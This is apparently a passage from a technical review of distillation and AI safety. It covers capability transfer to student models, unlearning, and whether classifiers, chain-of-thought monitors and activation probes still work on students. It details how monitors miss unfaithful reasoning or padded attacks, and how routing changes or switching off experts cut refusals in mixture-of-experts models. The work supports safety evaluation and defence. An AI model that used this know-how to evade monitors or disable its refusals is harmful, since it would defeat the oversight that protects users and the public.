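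One way a student can outperform its teacher is through sharpening, which concentrates the teacher's probability on its most likely outputs. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) reports students that clearly outperformed their teachers in a family of models that generate text by refining many tokens at once. It attributes this to some kinds of distillation having a sharpening effect, whereas ordinary training spreads probability over everything the teacher finds plausible. For example, if a teacher gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, squaring and rescaling these probabilities raises the right answer's share to 69%. Filtering for correct answers, as DeepSeek did, has a similar effect, because a problem the teacher solved one time in five would appear in the data only with correct solutions.

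A student that improves on its teacher in this way mostly learns to do reliably what the teacher already does occasionally. A tester can allow for this by giving the teacher many attempts at each task and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This gives a higher and safer estimate of the student's upper limit than the teacher's average score does.

### What lifts a student above its teacher

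A teacher's ability no longer limits the student once reinforcement learning follows distillation, because the reward no longer comes from the teacher. An exploit that runs earns the reward whether or not the teacher could have written it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work for testing students immediately after distillation, since a serious developer would continue training. Some defences that had seemed to keep a student weak failed after this further training. It is unclear how much of the final ability comes from the teacher, and *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that comparisons of distillation with reinforcement learning have produced conflicting results.

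A student can also exceed the limits found in its teacher's tests if it starts from a stronger pretrained model. That model may contain knowledge the teacher lacks, such as chemistry or the details of an obscure network protocol. Distillation on other subjects does little to remove this knowledge and may teach the student to reason with it. A tester would have to examine the starting model too, and even testing both models would not measure what the student can do with their combined abilities.

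A student that learns from several teachers can be more capable than tests of each teacher suggest. Suppose an attack needs two steps. One teacher succeeds at the first step 80% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and a second teacher's rates are reversed. If the steps are independent, each teacher completes the attack 8% of the time. A student that learned each step from the better teacher would complete it 64% of the time.

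Specialisation matters even with one teacher. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, observes that smaller models with stronger training often beat larger general models in the field they were trained for. Yu and colleagues' finance version of GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.61% on a financial reasoning test with a limited token budget, against 81.93% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model. This is thin evidence, because Kimi K3 wasn't the teacher and the scores are consistent with a test of 238 questions, on which the lead would be four questions.

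The comparison also assumes that the student gets no more computation and no better tools than the teacher had in its test. This is often false because the student is cheaper to run. For example, a teacher might complete an attack in 40% of attempts, while its student completes it in 10% but costs a tenth as much to run. Ten independent attempts by the student would then cost the same as one by the teacher, and at least one would succeed 65% of the time. An attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, so the main drawback of failed attempts is a greater chance of detection.

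A low score can also understate the teacher's capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI stressed that such results show minimum capabilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI said better supporting software, bigger budgets and human steering could improve them. This also applies to a score of zero. Even without such changes, twelve failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

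### OpenAI's study of hacking skill

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how cyber capability passes from teacher to student. OpenAI trained two versions of the same pretrained student on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers. The other learned from the final answers, tool use and reasoning summaries that customers see.

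After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cyber benchmarks. OpenAI then gave both students further reinforcement learning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the exact-reasoning student then led only with the most compute OpenAI tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports only that the advantage persisted at higher compute budgets and omits the reversal at lower ones.

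The study's most useful finding for testers is that the ranking of the two students by capability reversed depending on how much compute each could use. A test at a single modest compute budget would therefore have ranked them wrongly for an attacker who could afford more.

OpenAI takes the results to suggest that protecting hidden reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack capability. The results support a weaker version of this claim, because the student that never saw the hidden reasoning did better at most of the compute budgets, or at least at the lower ones. Javaheri and colleagues go further, finding that distillation on easily obtained outputs followed by reinforcement learning improved reasoning as much as training on the full hidden traces. They measured general reasoning, so their finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's result for cyber tasks at the highest compute.

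OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells access to the models and a rival that copies them can undercut it. The press accounts don't name the student or the benchmarks and give no scores, so readers can't tell how large either lead was. They also compare the two students only with each other. Comparing them with the teacher would have tested directly whether its capability sets a limit. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes the reinforcement learning as lightweight, and heavier training might change the order again. He also objects that hiding the reasoning creates its own safety risk, because customers, who pay for it, need it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

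Working outside OpenAI, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained a small student, Qwen3-4B, on the visible outputs and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without its hidden reasoning. The student's success rate rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a test of multi-step tasks in everyday apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Neither is a hacking test, but many of the skills overlap. Evaluators would learn very little about this student's capabilities from testing the original Qwen3-4B.

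### Why the safeguards stay behind

A student can learn a teacher's skills from any good answer, but it sees the teacher's safeguards only when a request triggers them, and even training on refusals doesn't reliably pass them on. Safeguards around the model, such as OpenAI's classifiers and its investigations of suspicious accounts, don't appear in the teacher's outputs. OpenAI gives the example of a student that learns from harmless coding and defensive security work and then helps with attacks that the teacher would have refused or its safeguards would have blocked.

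A student can be less capable than its teacher and still more dangerous to the public. If a company rates its teacher as acceptable because filters and account checks limit misuse of a known hacking ability, that rating applies only to the teacher with those safeguards in place. It doesn't cover a student that has half the hacking ability but no filters.

The same reasoning underlies the worry about adversarial distillation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to build or improve another. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, which some suspect was built or improved this way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the figures.

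| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests, but the public versions have them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or attacks, and the model completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

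The gap between the two columns is not a reliable measure of the loss in distillation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. An article in War on the Rocks argues that distillation explains less of Chinese models' performance than many in Washington believe, and credits DeepSeek-R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

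Developers seem unlikely to stop unauthorised distillation altogether. OpenAI says its defences cut the success rate of one kind of attack on hidden reasoning from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, but paying customers must still receive useful answers, and students learn from those too. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2 September 2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives to distil, even if they raise the cost or make the resulting models worse, and that broader policy tools might be needed. Safety evaluators therefore need to plan for students that nobody has tested and whose makers have no reason to rebuild the teacher's safeguards.

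### When losing a capability is the aim

A student that imitates its teacher can also fail to pick up a dangerous skill the teacher has. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget a harmful skill, a process called unlearning, but the skill usually returns after a little fine-tuning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the skill returns much more slowly in a student trained from scratch on the unlearned model's outputs.

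Their first experiment shows that models that behave alike can differ in how quickly they relearn a skill. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language quickly. A student trained from random weights to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. An arithmetic experiment, in which multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

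No real model has a teacher that completely lacks the unwanted skills, so the researchers next used teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Students trained from random weights on these teachers' outputs again resisted relearning much better than the teachers themselves. The results depended on how well the unlearning had worked. The weakest came from an arithmetic teacher with only 62% accuracy on the wanted skills and 6.8% on the unwanted ones. A better unlearning method left 80% accuracy on the wanted skills and 1.3% on the unwanted ones.

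Training a student from scratch is expensive. The researchers therefore propose damaging a copy of the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. If $\theta$ stands for the unlearned model's weights and $N$ for random noise, the student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the student is an intact copy, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is entirely random. In the main comparison, $\alpha$ was 0.6 and $\beta$ was 0.1, so each weight kept 40% of its value and received a little noise. More damage made the student more resistant but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained without the unwanted data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

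The method also made Gemma-2-2B, a real pretrained model, more resistant to relearning hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. However, general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and usefulness. The researchers suspect the cause was too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. A company that already plans to distil a model could add unlearning first at little extra cost.

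None of this helps with students like R1's, which started as intact Qwen and Llama models. If such a student already has dangerous knowledge, a teacher that has unlearned that knowledge can at most train the student to behave as if it lacked it. The bilingual model behaved this way before it relearned Korean.

### Which results carry over

A teacher's failure on a capability test can set a provisional upper limit for a student if the student was trained only to imitate that teacher, with no later reinforcement learning, and if the model the student was trained from failed the same test. The tester must also have given the teacher many attempts, with its safeguards off and at least the tools and compute that a user of the student could afford. Even then the limit is an estimate, so the teacher should have failed by a wide margin.

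Without those conditions, the score applies only to the teacher. Even when they are met, a limit measured on the teacher's public service doesn't apply to the student. A limit measured after unlearning applies only if the student started from random or heavily damaged weights.

Checking the student directly can be cheap once a test exists. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, but the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

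## Whether a monitor built for the teacher works on the student

Tests before release can't cover everything that users will ask of a student, so developers also monitor deployed models. They would like to reuse the teacher's monitors. They can reuse an output classifier if the student's answers resemble the teacher's. A monitor that reads written reasoning is harder to reuse, because the student's reasoning must drive its answers and mention what influenced them. An activation probe works only if the student's activations encode harm in the same way as the teacher's, which is the hardest condition to meet.

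### Classifiers that read only text

Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that text filters are easier to reuse across models than probes, because the words of an answer mean the same whichever model wrote them. A filter that reads only the user's prompt is even safer to reuse, because its error rates change only if the student attracts different users.

An output classifier's error rates do depend on the model, because two models write different mixtures of answers. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of a model's harmful answers that are of kind $k$, and $m_k$ the share of that kind that the classifier misses. Its overall miss rate is

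$$M = \sum_k \pi_k m_k$$

The false-alarm rate has the same form, summed over kinds of harmless answers. Replacing the teacher with a student leaves each $m_k$ roughly unchanged but changes the $\pi_k$.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier misses 10% of blunt harmful answers and 40% of harmful answers that come with warnings, like the anthrax answer from o1-mini's student. It also falsely flags 1% of ordinary harmless answers and 6% of harmless answers that discuss dangers at length. The teacher's harmful answers are all blunt, and its harmless answers are all ordinary. Among the student's answers, 40% of the harmful ones come with warnings, and 5% of the harmless ones discuss dangers at length.

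| Per 100,000 answers (hypothetical) | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 500 |
| Harmful answers missed | 10 (10%) | 110 (22%) |
| False alarms | 999 (1%) | 1,244 (1.25%) |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 8% | 24% |

The student produces five times as many harmful answers as the teacher, but eleven times as many reach users. A team that tracked only the share of alarms that were genuine would think the classifier had improved.

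Real classifiers vary at least this much with the kind of text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash read prompts and flagged requests for help with cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary traffic, 14.1% of harmless questions that resembled attacks, and 19.7% of harmless longer conversations about security.

A developer can measure the new rates by having people label some of the student's answers, including answers that the classifier passed. In ordinary traffic, 500 random answers from the hypothetical student would contain only two or three harmful ones, so answers to harmful test prompts would give a usable estimate with far fewer labels.

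### Whether students use the reasoning they write

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can fail because the reasoning doesn't affect the answer, or because it does but leaves out something important. Most evidence on models distilled from R1 suggests that the second problem is more serious for them.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that models favoured before and after reasoning on multiple-choice questions covering common sense, law school admission problems and science. Three of R1's students changed their answer in 65% of cases. Ordinary assistants did so in 25% of cases, and QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which the study classes as trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 24%. The students were also less certain before reasoning, so they had more use for it.

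Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it changed for 91% to 93% of the sentences from two R1 models and 4% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, it changed for 36% to 40% of the R1 models' sentences and 11% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Basu and Chakraborty credit reinforcement learning for the difference, but their methods section identifies the two R1 models as R1's 32B and 70B students, which DeepSeek trained without reinforcement learning. The result is therefore some evidence that distilled models use the reasoning they write, though a student's answer would also change often if the gap in the text merely confused it.

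Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They added a misleading hint to a model's reasoning, such as a claim that a reliable expert favoured another option. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the model to memorise a wrong answer. Both manipulations swayed R1's students more often than models that the study classes as trained by reinforcement learning. The students also more often wrote reasoning that justified the memorised answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models rely more on recall and less on reasoning.

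The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the second group included Qwen3-8B. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that this model learned to reason by distillation from a larger Qwen3 model, without reinforcement learning. Also, when a student follows a hint planted in its reasoning, the reasoning determines the answer, much as Lewis-Lim and colleagues found. The two studies are compatible if R1's students are easier to influence, whether through their reasoning or through their memory. The invented justifications remain a problem for a monitor, because they give a plausible argument for an answer that came from somewhere else.

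Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning omitted influences on the answer. They added a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the model switched to that answer. In the 7B and 8B students, reasoning that never acknowledged the cue often still moved the model towards the cued answer. A monitor that checked only whether the reasoning influenced the answer would have approved such reasoning.

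Models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges such a cue. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve open reasoning models with six kinds of hint, and the share of affected answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Young lists none of the twelve as distilled, so the study doesn't compare students with their teachers, but the variation makes it unsafe to assume that a Llama student of R1 would acknowledge hints as often as R1 does.

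Three ways of scoring the same answers in Young's data gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, so small differences between a teacher and a student would also mean little. Which text the monitor reads matters more, since a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers.

### Why imitation can produce reasoning that does no work

A student that learns from reasoning text has a loss with two parts, one for the reasoning $z$ and one for the final answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

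$$L = -\sum_t \log q(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}) - \log q(y \mid x, z)$$

The student can lower the second part of the loss by following the reasoning or by recalling the answer from the prompt alone, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two. If the student already knows the answer, it still has to predict the text of the reasoning but doesn't need to use it.

The student can also copy the answer from the end of the reasoning, which usually states it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that a student's confidence often jumped at the last step, and they suggest that the model needed the whole chain to reach that confidence. Copying would produce the same jump even if the earlier steps had no effect. The deletion results make pure copying unlikely in mathematics, but less so in judging reviews.

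Hu, Peng and colleagues propose a related explanation in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026). Reinforcement learning strengthens a long piece of reasoning only if it leads to a correct answer, whereas imitation gives filler and decisive steps the same weight. The student may therefore learn what long reasoning looks like without learning when it helps. The length of R1's reasoning on a problem had a correlation of 0.64 with the time people took to solve it. The correlation was 0.34 for R1's students and 0.53 for ordinary assistants of the same sizes and families. The students were still more accurate than those assistants, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%.

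Small students may be unable to use some of the steps they copy. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests this by giving a student the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish it. A developer could compare this rate with the student's success rate without help. If the teacher's steps make no difference, a monitor shouldn't treat similar steps as the cause of the student's answers.

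The reasoning text alone is also a poor guide to which steps matter. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) studied five reasoning models, three of them distilled from R1. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the reasoning, it identified the steps a model needed with at most about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the models' activations reached at least 80%. This favours using probes over reading the text, provided a working probe exists for the student.

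### Moving a probe to a model of another width

The activations at each layer of R1 form a vector of 7,168 numbers, while those of its 7B student have 3,584. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, so R1's probe has twice as many weights as the student has activations to read. Dropping half of the weights would not help, because the hundredth number in one model has no special relation to the hundredth in the other. (A monitor that reads R1's routes can't move at all, since the dense student has none.)

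A probe built for one model can fail on another even if both have the same width. Suppose one model represents harmful requests as $(1, 0)$ and harmless ones as $(0, 0)$, and another uses $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. Both separate the requests perfectly. A probe with weights $w = (1, 0)$ works on the first model but gives every request the same score on the second.

A developer can get round this by learning a matrix $A$ that turns the student's activations $h_S$ into estimates of the teacher's activations $h_T$. Both models read the same prompts, and the fit minimises

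$$\sum_x \lVert A\,h_S(x) - h_T(x) \rVert^2$$

The teacher's probe, with weights $w$ and constant $b$, can then read the estimate:

$$w \cdot (A h_S) + b = (A^\top w) \cdot h_S + b$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary probe on the student with weights $A^\top w$. Under plain least squares, the developer would get the same weights by training a student probe to predict $w \cdot h_T(x)$, the teacher probe's raw score on each prompt. The prompts therefore don't need labels, but the student's probe also learns the teacher probe's mistakes. The method needs the activations of both models, so an outsider who distilled a closed model through its public interface can't use it.

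The developer must also decide which layers to match. An earlier method, Command-V, simply matches them by relative depth. R1 has 61 layers and its 7B student has 28, so a probe at R1's layer 30 would read layer 13 of the student. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) instead lets several layers of one model contribute to each layer of the other, because very different models may not distribute computation across their layers in the same way.

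There are few direct tests of probes moved from one model to another, and none involves a safety monitor on a distilled student. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a Pythia research model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The moved probes worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets but poorly on those about code and language. Retraining them on the larger model's activations restored their performance.

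Retraining the monitor on the student requires labelled examples, a choice of layer and a new alarm threshold, but not the teacher. The student must also contain the information the monitor is meant to detect. Results from Nikankin and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. In every pairing of their five models, probes trained on one model's activations could predict which steps mattered to the other. They trained each probe from scratch on the activations it read, so the result supports retraining more than it supports moving a finished probe to another model.

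### How quickly a probe goes out of date

A probe can fail even when the new model has the same width and layers. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, changed the models in twelve ways and tested the same probes again. Some changes only compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely, and these did little harm. After LoRA fine-tuning, however, 43% to 54% of the tests showed a large drop, which Duan defines as a fall of at least 0.05 in AUC. (AUC is the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.)

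The table gives medians over all twelve changes, including the mild ones.

| What the probe detects | AUC before | Change in AUC | Change in share caught at 1% false alarms | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Unsafe requests among harmless lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

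The fourth column matters more in practice than the AUC. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe for harmful requests typically misses 10 more of every 100 such requests than it did before the change, even though its AUC is almost the same.

The information was usually still present but had shifted. In 42 tests, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. A learned map of the kind described above, fitted without labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan counted a case as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUC or got back above 0.70. That standard is fairly lenient, but the personal-data probes returned to an AUC of about 0.86.

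This evidence is most relevant to students like the ones Zhang and colleagues made by training finished assistants with LoRA, using o1-mini as the teacher. Such a student has the same width and number of layers as its starting model, so a probe for the starting model would be a better choice than one for the teacher. R1's students also share their starting models' dimensions, but they trained on far more data, and their activations may have moved much further. Duan tested only two models and no distillation, so the 43% to 54% figure can't be used to predict results for these students.

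In either case, retraining the monitor takes little data or time. Duan trained each probe on at most about 600 labelled prompts, and a developer who has the student's weights can collect the activations in an afternoon.

### When the text changes as well

Even on an unchanged model, a probe can fail on text unlike its training data. Kramár and colleagues built probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in prompts padded with whole code repositories.

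| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Standard attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reading the text | 11.4% | 55.4% |

The linear probe fails because it averages over all tokens, and an attack of 100 tokens in a prompt of 100,000 contributes only a thousandth of that average. The third probe instead scores a prompt by its worst short stretch, so padding can't dilute the signal. Training directly on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

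The study covers only user messages, but distillation could cause the same problem for a probe that reads a model's output. A student of R1 may write thousands of tokens of reasoning where its starting model wrote a paragraph. A developer who retrains a probe should therefore use the student's long answers rather than the short examples that came with the old probe.

Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the doubtful ones. Their main version sent about 8% of cases to the language model and made fewer errors than either detector alone. This may suit a new student, since the language model carries over better than the probe. But it relies on the probe being uncertain when it is wrong, and a probe that gives every request the same low score would send none to the language model.

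### Whether students come to resemble their teachers inside

Hu and colleagues found no evidence that distillation makes probes easier to move between teacher and student, which would be expected if distillation made their internal workings more alike. R1's average correlation with its six students was 0.32, lower than its 0.39 correlation with ordinary assistants of the same sizes and families, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09).

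Hu and colleagues recorded how many tokens each model spent reasoning about each problem, adjusted for the type of task, and correlated those patterns. They describe the result as representational drift, but they didn't measure activations. This cognitive measure shows which problems a model treats as hard and has no direct bearing on safety. Five of the six comparison models were not the ones DeepSeek started from, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with distillation.

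Other measures suggest that students do become more like their teachers. *ReJump* (2025) maps how a model moves between partial solutions, including when it backtracks, and finds that students are in most cases closer to their teachers than to their starting models. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) measures which sentences of a reasoning text receive the most attention inside a model. After a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the reasoning of R1's 7B student, its agreement with that teacher rose on every measure, in one case from 0.70 to 0.78. However, both models were reading the teacher's text, and two models can attend to the same sentences but represent their content quite differently.

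None of these measures can replace testing the teacher's probe on the student, because a student could match its teacher on all of them and still encode harmful intent along a direction that the probe doesn't measure.

### Using a student to audit its teacher

Some traits pass from teacher to student, so a student can also provide evidence about its teacher. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has proposed auditing a suspect model by distilling it into a more readable student, then checking the student for the suspect's traits. This could help when the suspect is hard to inspect, for example because its written reasoning reveals little.

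The audit assumes that the trait appears in the suspect's answers to the chosen prompts, that the student learns it from those answers, and that the student shows it more openly than the suspect does. The earlier experiments give mixed support for the first two assumptions. Blackmail passed to students through answers to general prompts, but DeepSeek's censorship didn't pass through answers about finance. An auditor who doesn't know what the trait is can't easily choose prompts that would reveal it, and a suspect that misbehaves only after a rare trigger may never misbehave while generating the training data.

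A student that is easier to interpret than the suspect model may also inherit fewer of its traits. Hidden signals pass best between models with the same starting weights, but a student that matches the suspect model this closely is no easier to interpret. A small student from another family might be easier to study, but it would probably inherit only traits that leave some trace in the training text.

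*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a method that might ease this conflict, because it keeps the same model and changes how it explains itself. A frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher and answers prompts that contain a cue. The teacher also receives private information that encourages it to describe how it used or rejected the cue. Another model screens out unclear or inconsistent explanations. The student, which starts from the same weights, then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the private information. The drawback for an audit is that the developer must choose the cues in advance. The student might also learn to write good explanations for those cues but fail to mention others.

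Finding the trait in a student is useful evidence that the teacher has it if a control student, trained on another model's answers to the same prompts, doesn't show it. Failing to find it is much weaker evidence that the teacher lacks it, because a hidden trait could be lost in distillation. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) describes distillation as a lossy projection of the teacher's behaviour, meaning that a student can match the teacher's main score and still lack other things the teacher had.

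To put hypothetical numbers on this, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous trait. If it does, the trait passes to the student half of the time, and the auditor's test detects an inherited trait 80% of the time. The test also gives a false positive for 5% of students whose teachers lack the trait. A positive result then raises the probability from 10% to 47%:

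$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.47$$

A clean result lowers it only to about 7%. Training more students would help somewhat, since students of the same teacher can differ widely, as they did in the deletion experiments. But if the prompts never bring out the trait, every student will look clean.

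## Where safety behaviour sits in an expert-routed model

Most of the students discussed so far are dense, but R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, as are many of the models companies now deploy. A safety test of such a model may cover only some routes through its experts, and how far the results apply to the other routes depends on which parts of the model produce its refusals.

Researchers have proposed three accounts of how refusals arise in an expert-routed model. The first is that refusals depend on a few safety-critical experts, so a prompt that avoids those experts might get a harmful answer. The second is that they depend on the router, whose choices can keep a model safe even when its experts are not. The third is that refusal is spread across many experts and other components, so no single small part of the model matters very much. All three have some experimental support, but it is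 weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

### A few experts

*SAFEx* (NeurIPS, 2025) argues that refusals rely on particular experts, a weakness it calls positional vulnerability. It uses three groups of prompts: plain harmful requests, the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks, and harmless requests. It estimates $p(e \mid X)$ for each expert $e$ and each sample $X$ of prompts, where $p(e \mid X)$ is the share of tokens, including those in the model's reply, that the expert processes.

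A single sample can make an expert look important by luck. The researchers therefore drew $K$ samples from each group, listed the $N$ busiest experts in each sample, and kept only the experts that appeared on every list:

$$E_{\text{top}} = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \text{Top-}N \text{ experts by } p(e \mid X^{(k)})$$

An expert with an even chance of making each list would survive ten independent samples only about once in a thousand tries.

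Comparing the surviving lists gives two groups. The Harmful Content Detection Group contains experts that are often activated on both plain and jailbroken requests, while the Harmful Response Control Group contains those often activated only on plain ones. The reasoning is that a jailbreak still contains harmful content to detect but often no longer gets a refusal, so the experts activated less on jailbreaks should be the ones that produce refusals.

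The researchers checked the detection group by training a probe for harmful prompts on each expert's output. These probes did better than probes on five randomly chosen experts nearby, so the detection experts carry more information about harm, though this doesn't prove that the model uses it. They checked the control group by switching it off and counting refusals of plain harmful requests. The last column below gives the refusal rate afterwards as a share of the rate before.

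| Model | Experts switched off | Refused before | Refused after | Share of refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 76% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 76% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 72% |

*SAFEx* reports that Qwen3's refusal rate fell by 22 percentage points, a large effect for 0.2% of the experts. But roughly three quarters of refusals survived in every model, so the control group can't be the only thing that produces them.

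The definition of the control group also leaves room for doubt. It ignores the harmless prompts, although *SAFEx* reports that these activate experts in much the same pattern as plain harmful requests. An expert could therefore enter the group simply because it handles plainly worded text, harmful or not, and jailbreaks are not plainly worded. Switching off such an expert might reduce refusals by making the whole model worse.

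The June 2025 version of *SAFEx* does not report the obvious check, which is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen experts. But when the researchers left out the stability step, they got a different set of 15 experts for Qwen3, and switching those off caused a drop of only 7 points. This partly makes up for the missing test, because it shows that the size of the effect depends on which experts are switched off. The NeurIPS version adds some evidence from the opposite direction, since small weight changes aimed at the control group improved refusals of adversarial prompts.

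*SAFEx* also concludes that mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than dense ones. Jailbreaks cut refusals by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B. But the dense model uses 32 billion parameters per token and the mixture-of-experts model only about 3 billion, so the comparison is not a fair test of routing, and a small dense model might have done just as badly.

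Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, looked for safety experts in a more direct way. They paired each harmful prompt with two replies, a refusal and a harmful answer, and compared how often each expert ran on the tokens of the two replies. If $p_i$ is the share of those tokens that expert $i$ processes, its score is

$$\Delta_i = p_i(\text{refusal}) - p_i(\text{harmful answer})$$

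Their method, SteerMoE, makes the router favour experts at one end of this scale and avoid those at the other, without changing any expert's weights. In the study's summary, this raised safe responses by up to 20% and lowered them by 41%. Both figures are changes in percentage points on a single test. The gain came from Qwen3-30B-A3B on a jailbreak test, where safe responses rose from 7% to 27%. The loss came from Mixtral on a set of 100 malicious instructions, where they fell from 66% to 25%. Simple averages over three sets of plain harmful requests are more representative:

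| Model | Normal routing | Favouring refusal experts | Favouring the opposite experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.0% | 81.0% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.3% | 100% | 74.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 99.7% | 99.3% | 94.3% |

Three of these models had almost no room to improve. The effect in the other direction ranged from 5 to 35 points, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

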